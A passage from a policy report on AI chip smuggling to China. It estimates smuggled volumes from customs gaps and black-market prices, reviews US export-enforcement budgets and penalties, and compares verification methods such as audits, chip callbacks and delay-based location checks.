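Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for controlled chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives about 100,000 chips. The listings are good evidence that a market existed, but they are poor evidence of its size because many sellers gave no figure, some listings were probably fake, and the largest deals are unlikely to go through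 a public forum.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, combines the CNAS median for 2024 with a new simulation for 2025. The simulation's median is 312,000 H100-equivalents, which brings the two-year total to 452,000. The 2025 estimate was 240,000 before the Super Micro charges became public, so that one indictment raised it by 30%.

| Median, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
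|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Part of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips people smuggled. About a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate are A100s, but ChinaTalk counts every one as a full H100. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes a larger share of Blackwell chips, which raises its total in H100-equivalents much more than its chip count. The gap in chip count for that year is smaller, 280,000 against 216,000.

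All three estimates depend on much of the same journalism. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of vendors directly from CNAS, and the people behind the other two estimates gave feedback on its report. If the news reports overstated the number of active vendors, all three totals would be too high, so the agreement between them is weak confirmation. On April 30, 2026, Epoch AI also added its smuggling estimate to its public data on who owns AI chips, so that data is not an independent check on the estimate.

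### The gap in the customs records

Customs records offer a more independent check because they do not rely on journalists or prosecutors. Every shipment from Malaysia to China should appear twice, as a Malaysian export and as a Chinese import. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics, and a large mismatch between them can be a sign of smuggling.

In September 2026, Juniewicz made this comparison for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Juniewicz also wrote the April estimate for Epoch AI, but the customs figures are new evidence.

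Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap quite well. A trader in Malaysia has a strong reason to hide the shipment, because sending the chips to China breaks US law and has required a Malaysian permit since 2025. The buyer in China has much less reason to hide it. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that had come from one Asian country and were about to leave for another, falsely declared as electric components. If a shipment like that gets through and the importer declares it correctly, it is counted as servers in China's import figures but not in Malaysia's export figures.

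There are innocent explanations too. Customs agencies usually record imports by the country where the goods were made, but exports by the destination the seller declares. If a factory in Malaysia sells an ordinary server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may never enter Malaysia's export figures, and the two countries may classify the same machine differently. Import values also normally include freight and insurance, but those costs add only a few percent, too little to explain the gap between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion.

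It would help to know whether Malaysia records exporting more servers to Hong Kong than Hong Kong reports receiving and keeping. This comparison would not be conclusive, because smugglers also use Hong Kong and the trade category for servers includes machines without controlled chips.

If the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would be worth about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price implied by the Super Micro entry. If the importers declared black-market prices, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, it would be worth roughly 90,000 to 120,000. Either figure is consistent with a total of 300,000 or 660,000, if the rest came through Singapore, Thailand, Taiwan and elsewhere. The customs test makes very small totals less plausible but does little to narrow the upper end, since a shipment with false papers in both countries leaves no gap.

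Import surges are a weaker clue. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese figures showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Malaysia was building large data centers at the time, and import figures don't show whether the chips stayed in the country or were shipped elsewhere.

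Few shipping records identify a restricted chip by name. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. Chinese procurement records also showed universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These figures are a minimum because C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents.

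### What black-market prices show

Prices may react to enforcement within weeks, long before court cases or comparisons of customs data would reveal any effect. If enforcement makes chips scarcer in China, buyers there should pay more than buyers in the United States. In 2024 the difference seems to have been small. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips did not cost much more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that smugglers had little trouble finding supply.

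That changed in 2026. Pan, Mo and Chen of Reuters reported on April 30 that the price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips had nearly doubled in China, to about 7 million yuan ($1 million). Benzinga's *Nvidia's Forbidden Fruit* gives the American prices from the same report, so readers can calculate the premium. A later *Financial Times* report, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, put the price of Nvidia's own version of the server, the DGX B300, above 8 million yuan.

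| Period | Price in China | Price in the United States | Premium in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | about $500,000 | about 14% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | about $550,000 | about 80% |
| Mid-2026 | over 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) | $400,000 to $550,000 | 100% to 175% |

The last row gives a range because sources differ on the American price. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives about $400,000, well below the Reuters figure, perhaps because the prices are for different configurations. Either way, the premium at least doubled the price.

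The timing suggests that enforcement was one cause of the price rise. The four industry sources who spoke to Pan and colleagues said prices had been climbing since early 2026 but rose sharply after the gray market came under pressure. The Next Web (2026) links the rise to the March arrest of Super Micro's co-founder. Brokers cannot easily replace a supplier of that size, and other suppliers may have become more cautious.

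But the same sources described strong demand from Chinese technology companies, which can raise prices even when smuggling continues at the same rate. Comparing Chinese prices with American ones removes the effect of worldwide demand, but not of a boom specific to China. Chinese policy also contributed to the price increases. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customs had frozen imports of chips that Washington had approved for sale, which sent some buyers to the black market. Even servers with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan, which suggests that buyers were short of almost any usable Nvidia hardware.

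Figures on the number of servers sold would help show whether enforcement or demand caused most of the price increase, but no one has published them. Sales should have fallen as prices rose if enforcement was the main cause, and held steady or grown if demand was. Enforcement probably did reduce supply in the first half of 2026, since several sources in the trade said so and the price moved when one would expect. It is unclear how much of the increase this explains.

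A high premium also makes smuggling more profitable. At the April prices, moving one server from the United States to China was worth about $450,000 before bribes, freight and other costs, up from roughly $70,000 a few months earlier. Enforcement has to keep up with this growing incentive. If the price later falls, demand may have cooled or smugglers may have found new routes.

### Is smuggling continuing in 2026?

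None of the volume estimates covers 2026. In April, Epoch AI was unsure whether smuggling was rising or falling, because the authorities had disrupted several major operations and the United States had formally loosened its controls, which could reduce the incentive to smuggle. Prices suggest that supply tightened after that, and the Malaysian seizure in October shows that people were still trying to smuggle chips.

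Evidence from AI models themselves also suggests that Chinese developers have continued to get restricted chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of Chinese models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Training starts from initial values and changes them. The study recovered traces of the initial values and searched for the hardware settings that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the previous generation. The researchers confirmed two of the six matches on physical Blackwell chips.

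The fingerprint shows what hardware created the initial weights, so the same kind of hardware probably trained the model. It cannot show how many chips a company used or where they were. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) points out that the companies may have used data centers outside China. Epoch AI excludes such use from its smuggling estimate because the chips never enter China and US rules generally allowed it at the time.

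## What can US enforcement agencies do with their money, staff and penalties?

BIS had $122 million for export enforcement in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), roughly the price of 120 Nvidia B300 servers on the Chinese black market in April. Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the money covered 299 positions and that 25 enforcement officials worked abroad. Enforcement staff police all dual-use goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts, not only AI chips.

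### Budgets and posts

BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but much of the growth went to work other than export enforcement. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, counts 182 new positions over those years. More than half went to a new office that looks for foreign threats in American technology supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars. Enforcement grew from 171 to 247 positions, while licensing stayed at about 218.

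For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget by 59%, to $303 million. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) set aside $106 million of that for 226 more agents and officers abroad. The House Appropriations Committee backed the full amount, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Its Senate counterpart proposed much less, according to the same outlet's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress settled on $235 million, according to the House committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*.

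| Fiscal year | Requested | House committee | Senate committee | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414 million | stopgap only |

The 2027 request would raise enforcement funding to $301 million, with 669 positions and 65 officers abroad. It covers 1,077 positions across the whole bureau, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Appropriators from both parties seem willing to fund most of the request. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* provides the full amount, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* provides 92%. But the fiscal year began without a final budget.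 The stopgap that Smith (2026) describes in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* runs only to December 11, and such measures usually hold agencies near the previous year's funding level.

The number of people BIS has hired is harder to establish. The number of enforcement positions rose by 52 between fiscal 2024 and 2026, about a quarter of what the administration had sought. The number of officers abroad roughly doubled from the 12 reported in Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The law firm Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that BIS began recruiting after the 2026 increase, but gives no headcount. Funded positions can also stay empty, and GAO found that 9% of the bureau's were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

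### How much can one officer cover?

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed at embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. The 12 officers in post averaged about 135 checks each, or two to three a week, on top of travel, reports and meetings with local officials. The total covers every kind of controlled good, and BIS does not give a separate figure for AI chips.

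Only 54 of the checks took place before the goods left. BIS handled about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 560 for each of these checks. Most AI chips bound for Southeast Asia needed no license at the time, so there was usually no application to prompt a check.

Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, equal in value to about 13,000 eight-chip servers at $500,000 each. At that rate, a year's imports would amount to nearly 39,000 servers with some 310,000 chips. If all 25 of BIS's officers abroad did nothing but check servers in Malaysia, each would have about 1,500 new ones to account for every year. This is a rough calculation, because the import figure includes gaming cards and loose components.

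The task looks more manageable when measured in sites. The Super Micro auditors recorded 2,107 supposed servers in one warehouse. At that density, a year of Malaysian imports would fit into fewer than 20 buildings, and a small team could visit each several times. BIS could probably cover the largest buyers with its current staff if it knew where their servers were supposed to be. It could not cover hundreds of small resellers, whose stock may be gone within days.

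### Prosecutions and corporate penalties

Between President Trump's return to office and mid-November 2026, prosecutors charged seventeen defendants in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Some have pleaded guilty, and others await trial or are beyond the reach of US authorities. These investigations are a small part of BIS's criminal work, which led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025, including those of people who smuggled guns to Mexico and a man who filed false export papers for a stolen-car ring.

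BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties, including forfeitures and restitution, in calendar 2025, up from $16 million the year before. But a few settlements with large companies account for most of the civil penalties. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million for 2025.

| Company | BIS penalty | What it supplied | Recipient |
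|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence (July 2025) | $95 million | chip-design software and hardware | a Chinese military university |
| Exyte (January 2026) | $1.5 million | parts for a chip factory | SMIC |
| Applied Materials (February 2026) | $252 million | chipmaking equipment | SMIC |
| Bosch (June 2026) | $36 million | sensors and automotive software | Huawei |

None of these cases concerned AI chips. The research firm Kharon found that almost all of the penalties in the first months of 2026 were for sales to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Such cases still matter to the AI controls, since better tools could help SMIC make substitutes for Nvidia's chips, but they don't show that BIS has become better at catching chip smugglers.

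The companies also behaved differently from smugglers. Applied Materials shipped ion implanters, machines that change the electrical properties of silicon, to its South Korean subsidiary for final assembly and testing, and then to SMIC. Its trade staff had concluded that the work in South Korea made the machines foreign, as customs law often does, but the EAR has no such test (Edwards 2026, *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*). BIS alleged 54 violations involving about $118 million of equipment and imposed the maximum penalty.

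Bosch overlooked a change to the foreign direct product rule. Miller Chevalier reports that BIS blamed this partly on a small American compliance team without enough expertise. Bosch disclosed the violations itself. According to BIS (2026), it had shipped about $72 million worth of goods, so the maximum legal penalty would have been around $145 million, and it paid a quarter of that. Exyte also disclosed its violations and paid less than a third of its maximum. These discounts give companies a good reason to disclose violations, but they are of little use to someone who runs a front company.

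BIS's leaders often cite the money that enforcement brings in as a reason to expand the bureau. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, compared the $87 million that enforcement cost in fiscal 2025 with about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House panel that new agents would pay for themselves, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The department wanted nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support staff, or about $485,000 a post.

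Fine revenue is a weak argument for hiring more agents, even if the arithmetic holds. The average return depends on a handful of large settlements, and the next hundred agents may not find another case as large as Applied Materials. An agency that had to earn its budget in fines would also have reason to pursue the wrong cases. It would gain most from large companies that misread the rules and can pay, and would lose money pursuing smugglers who can't. Revenue also doesn't measure the value of stopping a shipment, which is keeping the chips out of China.

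### Does crime pay?

Economists often treat deterrence as an expected-cost calculation. A smuggler who cares only about money compares the profit from a sale with the penalty, reduced by the chance of escaping it and by the years before it arrives:

expected profit = margin − (chance of detection × chance of collecting the penalty × discount for delay × penalty)

The maximum civil penalty under the Export Control Reform Act is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A B300 server that sold for $1 million in China in April 2026 could therefore bring a penalty of $2 million. The smuggler's margin was about $450,000, before freight and bribes. Epoch AI's median for the share of smuggling that becomes known is 25%, which is used here as the chance of detection. If the penalty comes three years later, $2 million is worth about $1.5 million today at a discount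 rate of 10% a year.

| Period and situation of the smuggler | Margin | Expected penalty | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025, always pays if caught | $70,000 | $214,000 | −$144,000 |
| Late 2025, pays one time in ten | $70,000 | $21,000 | $49,000 |
| April 2026, always pays if caught | $450,000 | $376,000 | $74,000 |
| April 2026, pays one time in ten | $450,000 | $38,000 | $412,000 |

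At late 2025 prices, a smuggler whom the United States could reach would have lost money on average. Smuggling broke even at about an 8% chance of detection. By April 2026 that break-even chance had risen to 30%, because the smuggler's profit margin had grown much faster than the maximum penalty.

Raising the maximum penalty from $2 million to $4 million makes little difference to a broker in Shenzhen or Taipei, because the United States may never collect any of it. Steven Chang, the Super Micro manager in Taiwan, is still at large. Organizers can also pay a straw purchaser in the United States a modest fee to take the legal risk, then replace that person after an arrest.

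The table leaves out prison, which probably frightens an American resident more than any fine. It also overstates the risk of a penalty, because investigators and journalists learn of many shipments that never lead to a case.

Seizures work even against people no court can reach, because a smuggler whose server is taken before delivery loses the purchase price at once. In late 2025, when a server cost about $500,000 and the smuggler's margin was $70,000, seizing one in eight would have wiped out the profit. At April's prices, officials would have had to seize about 45%. BIS reported 232 seizures and 705 detentions of goods in fiscal 2025, but those totals cover all products, so they don't show how close BIS came to seizing that share of smuggled servers.

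The same reasoning applies to companies, with larger numbers. Applied Materials feared that waiting for a license could put $1 billion a year in sales at risk, according to Kharon. Its penalty came almost four years after the last shipment but was more than double the value of the equipment, so the company almost certainly lost money on those sales. A firm that keeps half of its revenue as profit breaks even if it has a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum penalty (ignoring the delay). The chance may well be higher for a large supplier with auditors, employees who might talk and a reputation to protect.

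Peters has asked Congress for higher fines, noting that the law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million per violation. Matching that sum would do little about AI servers. Fines can already reach twice the value of a sale, or $2 million for a $1 million server, so the higher fixed amount would matter only for sales worth less than $600,000. Giving BIS ten years instead of five to bring a case, a proposal described by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026), might help more, because export investigations are slow and some offenders now escape when time runs out. Neither change would help find a shipment or arrest someone abroad.

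### Money, computers or political will?

Kessler says that his investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The 2027 request would slightly more than double it. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* made a similar case when the enforcement staff numbered 247, with officers in nine places abroad and offices in only 12 American cities. More staff would surely mean more checks and prosecutions, but people disagree about how much of the problem that would solve.

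GAO found that BIS could not really tell how many people it needed. The bureau's last long-term workforce plan was made in 2016 and dropped out of its budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS officials could not explain what happened to the plan because the people who had worked on it had left. Commerce agreed to do proper workforce planning. Without a workload analysis, there is no clear reason to prefer 669 staff to 500 or 1,000.

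BIS staff lose some of their time to old computer systems. GAO found that information about license applications is spread across several classified and unclassified systems, and that the Defense, Energy and State departments, which also review the applications, lack ready access to all of it. Officials in those departments also complained that BIS had removed agreed license conditions without asking them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would authorize $25 million a year through 2029, apparently for modern software and data systems. That is about a seventh of the extra money the administration wants for enforcement, and it may be the better bargain, because officers who can compare a buyer's orders across several sellers can choose much better which warehouses to visit.

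Exporters complain more about licensing. Miller Chevalier describes significant staff turnover, slower decisions and less contact with the public. BIS's figures show little change in the average decision time, which was 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, despite a 43-day government shutdown. Both accounts may be right, since BIS's average leaves out applications still waiting for a decision. In June 2026 a bipartisan group of senators proposed a reform of the licensing process that includes technical advisory committees (Bennet 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*).

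The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* criticizes the 2027 request for putting nearly all of the new money into enforcement and little into licensing or guidance. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, likewise observes that official training and outreach have slowed as fines have risen. BIS answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, almost 5,000 more than the year before, though a shortage of published guidance could itself lead to more inquiries. Slow licensing did not cause much of the smuggling described so far, because the declared sales usually needed no license. Licensing delays matter more now that BIS requires licenses for shipments to five transit countries. If honest buyers there wait months for a license, some may turn to resellers who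 don't ask questions.

A lack of money doesn't explain everything BIS has left undone. Adding a company to the Entity List takes some research and a notice, and BIS added about 140 names in 2025. Miller Chevalier found that it added none in the first half of 2026. The administration was then negotiating with China over trade and had already suspended the rule on affiliates of listed companies, so the pause was probably a political choice. The White House's support for BIS's budget has also wavered. In March 2025 it withheld $20 million that Congress had granted, about a tenth of BIS's funding, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Within weeks it asked for the 59% increase.

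The most serious charge, made by insiders to CBS News, is that top Commerce Department officials impeded smuggling investigations. The Commerce and Justice Departments gave a different account in a joint statement, saying that Commerce opened the Megaspeed investigation in 2024 and checked the company's premises in June 2025, and that Justice then took the lead. That shows investigators worked on one prominent case, but it doesn't answer the allegation about others. The Megaspeed investigation was still open 17 months after the check. An inspector general's review of which cases stalled, and who stalled them, would be more useful than either side's account.

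### Private auditors and paid informants

Even $450 million would not close the gap between BIS's resources and its task, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper suggests that BIS accredit private auditors to trace a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records, inspect data centers and check whether sellers had properly screened their customers. BIS could require an audit as a condition of an export. No accreditation system exists yet, but banks and listed companies have long paid for broadly similar outside audits.

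An auditor may go easy on a client it wants to keep, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. To reduce this risk, BIS itself could choose the auditor, repeat a random sample of the inspections and withdraw accreditation from firms that miss obvious fakes. BIS would need staff for this, though far fewer than if it did every inspection.

Auditors would also need export declarations, which are now confidential. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a secure platform through which BIS could share them. Neither a private American firm nor a BIS agent has the right to enter a Malaysian data center without permission, so the seller would have to write access for auditors into the sales contract. That contract would bind only the buyer who signed it, and a reseller who had already passed the servers on could do little to help the auditor. The audits would probably work best for large data centers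 that expect to buy again, since they could lose their next order if they failed.

Rewards for informants could help agencies catch smaller dealers. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee backed a proposal urging BIS to pay people who report illegal exports of advanced chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). A warehouse worker who removes Nvidia labels for an hourly wage has little reason to protect the owner. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The same share of the Applied Materials penalty would have been $25 million to $76 million.

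BIS already has more leads than it can follow, and a large reward for tips would bring in many more, some mistaken or malicious. The bureau would need analysts to sort them before the program could help. A reward based on fines also gives informants nothing when the smuggler is abroad and doesn't pay. BIS could avoid this problem by paying a fixed sum for each server that agents recover, which would also encourage people to report smuggling before the goods leave.

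Defense lawyers will attack a witness who stands to make millions from a conviction. Prosecutors can limit the damage by using the tip only to find physical evidence, as agents did with the pallets in New Jersey. Companies may also worry that employees will go to the government without telling the compliance department. A well-run firm would then lose the chance to stop the order itself, though at Super Micro internal objections allegedly had no effect.

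## How can anyone check where a chip is after it is sold?

To find a missing chip, an auditor needs a record of where it should be and evidence of where it is. BIS can tell from license applications and export filings how many chips a company has received, but the general record-keeping rules don't require the company to log what it still has. Avellar and Grunewald, who proposed the private auditors, compare ten ways of checking chips, buyers and uses. They chose methods that someone could introduce within about a year and used their own judgment, not trials, to rate how well each would work.

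### Papers, visits and cameras

Tracing documents is probably the cheapest method. An auditor picks chips at random and follows them through the purchase order, invoice, air waybill, tracking data and warehouse log, looking for a quantity or address that changes. Software can do much of the reading, and nobody has to enter a data center. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method low, because documents are easy to forge and the trail usually stops at the first resale. An auditor has no right to see a Malaysian reseller's books, for example. Tracing can help confirm that American firms are not selling directly to banned customers, but it would be less effective against the routes in the court cases, which ran through intermediaries.

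On-site inspection gets a high rating. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips and compare their serial numbers with those the company reported. After the alleged staging of dummy servers in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald add that inspectors should also check the identity of everyone who meets them, look for tampered stickers and test whether the machines work. The best test is to have a running chip sign a message with its built-in secret key, which a dummy cannot do.

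An enforcement post costs BIS about $485,000 a year and each officer makes 135 checks, so a visit costs roughly $3,600, less than 1% of the price of one server. A full count of a large data center would cost much more. Even a thorough visit shows only what was there that day, and a company with advance notice can borrow servers or set up fake ones.

Video is cheaper. In one version, BIS or an auditor installs fixed cameras, each in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one is filmed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material similarly, with cameras in tamper-evident housings. In the other version, an employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. This needs no installation, but the company under inspection controls the camera. Avellar and Grunewald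 rate both versions medium, partly because software can now generate a convincing fake feed in real time.

Cameras also miss whatever happens in undeclared rooms. The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons program in the 1980s partly because of its early focus on inspecting facilities.

### Calling chips back

BIS could ask owners to send in selected chips rather than visit the chips itself. Under this proposal, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a chip with a particular serial number to a nearby American embassy or consulate, where staff would examine and return it. If the owner failed to send it, BIS would investigate or inspect the site.

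A few requests can reveal a large diversion. If a share *f* of a company's chips is missing and BIS asks for *n* of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one missing chip is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If half the chips are gone, four requests give a 94% chance of finding out. If a tenth are gone, 22 requests give a 90% chance, and if only one in a hundred is gone, the same chance takes about 230 requests. These numbers hardly depend on how many chips the company owns, so the method suits large buyers, who can also spare a chip for a few days. Operators already replace some chips that fail. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year.

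Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can spot a swapped serial number, and BIS would need a registry of chips and owners to draw from. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They rate the method high, perhaps too high. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so an organized smuggler could sometimes retrieve a chip in time, though doing so repeatedly would be expensive and risky. In Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, several processors share a board, so the owner would have to send more than one chip.

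### Timing a signal

Delay-based location checks work over a network, so nobody has to visit the chip. A landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and measures how long the reply took. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. The number is new each time, so the owner cannot record an old answer and replay it.

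Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so half the round-trip time gives the limit:

greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip and network equipment take up some of the time. Radio links and hollow-core fiber carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so if an opponent could build such a link, the safe limit is 1,500 km.

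The table applies both speeds to three possible server locations. Distances are approximate and measured in a straight line from the server to the nearest point in mainland China or on the island of Hainan. If a reply arrives in less than the time shown, the chip cannot be in either place.

| Server location | Distance to China | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at 300 km per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
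| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 milliseconds | 13 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 8 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 130 km | 1.3 milliseconds | 0.9 milliseconds |

A chip that is really in Singapore, or just across the border in Johor, can easily pass the check because it can reply to a local server in a few milliseconds. Near Hanoi, ordinary network delays could take up all the time allowed for a reply, so the server would have to be very close to the data center.

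An owner can delay a chip's reply to a server but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply could come from a diverted chip or a congested network, so the server's operator has to accept some slow replies to avoid rejecting legitimate chips. A smuggler can exploit this allowance by putting a relay near the server and connecting it by private fiber to a chip elsewhere. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, calculate that each extra millisecond allowed can hide about 100 km of fiber. If the fastest legitimate reply takes 3 milliseconds and the cut-off is 8, a relay could hide about 500 km. That distance matters near the Chinese border, but a chip in Hainan could not meet a 10-millisecond cut-off for a server in Singapore.

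Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio and security hardware in the same package as the chip, so that the signal bypasses the owner's computers. In their simulations, the spread of reply times for signals that were not relayed fell to 2.6 milliseconds, and the check rejected every attempt to relay a signal from 300 km away. But they simulated a single device on an otherwise idle cell, and the design needs new hardware and a private 5G cell at every site.

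The simpler version, which uses ordinary networks, could run on existing chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They report that a rudimentary prototype has worked on H100s. This is useful evidence that the signing and timing are possible, but much weaker evidence about how the system would perform across thousands of data centers whose owners may be trying to cheat.

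The method cannot locate a chip that is in a shipping container or switched off, and it does not identify who is using a chip over the network. Someone who extracted the secret key or took control of a landmark server could forge results, but smugglers would most likely keep the chip offline instead.

The seller can notice a missing check-in only if it expects one, so it would need a list of serial numbers and a deadline for the first check-in. Company-1's purchases from Super Micro averaged about $310 million a quarter. If Super Micro had given servers 90 days to check in from Southeast Asia and held back further orders until they did, the alleged scheme might have ended after a few hundred million dollars in sales. That would still be a large loss, and those servers would already be in China.

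### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already offers software, Fleet Intelligence, that can indicate which country a chip is in. Announced in December 2025, it measures communication delays and does not use GPS, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder. Nvidia presents it mainly as a tool for running large groups of chips efficiently, for instance by finding overheated machines and faulty drivers.

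Customers could originally choose whether to install Nvidia's location-tracking software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Few smugglers would choose to do so. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on November 30 that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to install the software. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as Megaspeed, that specialize in renting out AI chips.

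The requirement could expose a gap like the one in Megaspeed's inventory much sooner if Nvidia compares the chips that report with the chips each customer bought. However, Rajaraman and colleagues warn that an operator can disable or remove such software. A company that claims to be using the chips itself, as Company-1 allegedly did, might also escape the requirement by not counting as a neocloud.

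### Checking customers and the computing they sell

Customer checks happen before delivery, when a seller can still refuse the order. According to Avellar and Grunewald, most sellers collect a customer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and a few check local business registries. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald want sellers to also identify the real owners, senior managers and data-center sites, and to search corporate filings for links to blacklisted companies. Commercial software can do much of the searching. The checks take some staff time and require a software subscription, but they don't require access to the buyer's premises. They fail against a new company whose owners look clean, and they cannot detect whether a buyer changes its plans after the sale.

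An outside audit of those checks would mainly catch careless or complicit sellers. For example, an auditor could ask why anyone approved the Tampa property company's supercomputer order. An even simpler test is to compare the declared use with the buyer's real business, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it low because a smuggler can set up or buy a company in a plausible line of business.

Auditors could also measure how much computing a cloud company sells to each customer, using its billing records and logs:

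total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips

A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and uses 40% of their peak 16-bit speed performs about 10²⁴ operations. A regulator could set a limit on that total and ask providers to report customers who exceed it. Providers would have to open commercially sensitive records to auditors, and customers could split their work among several companies unless those companies shared data. The limit would also miss harmful projects that need little computing power. But since the November 2026 rule, the licensing of some chips has depended on whom a foreign data center serves, so these records matter more than they did when Avellar and Grunewald wrote.

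### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of checking on exported AI chips. Senators introduced their version on May 8, 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), and House members introduced theirs a week later.

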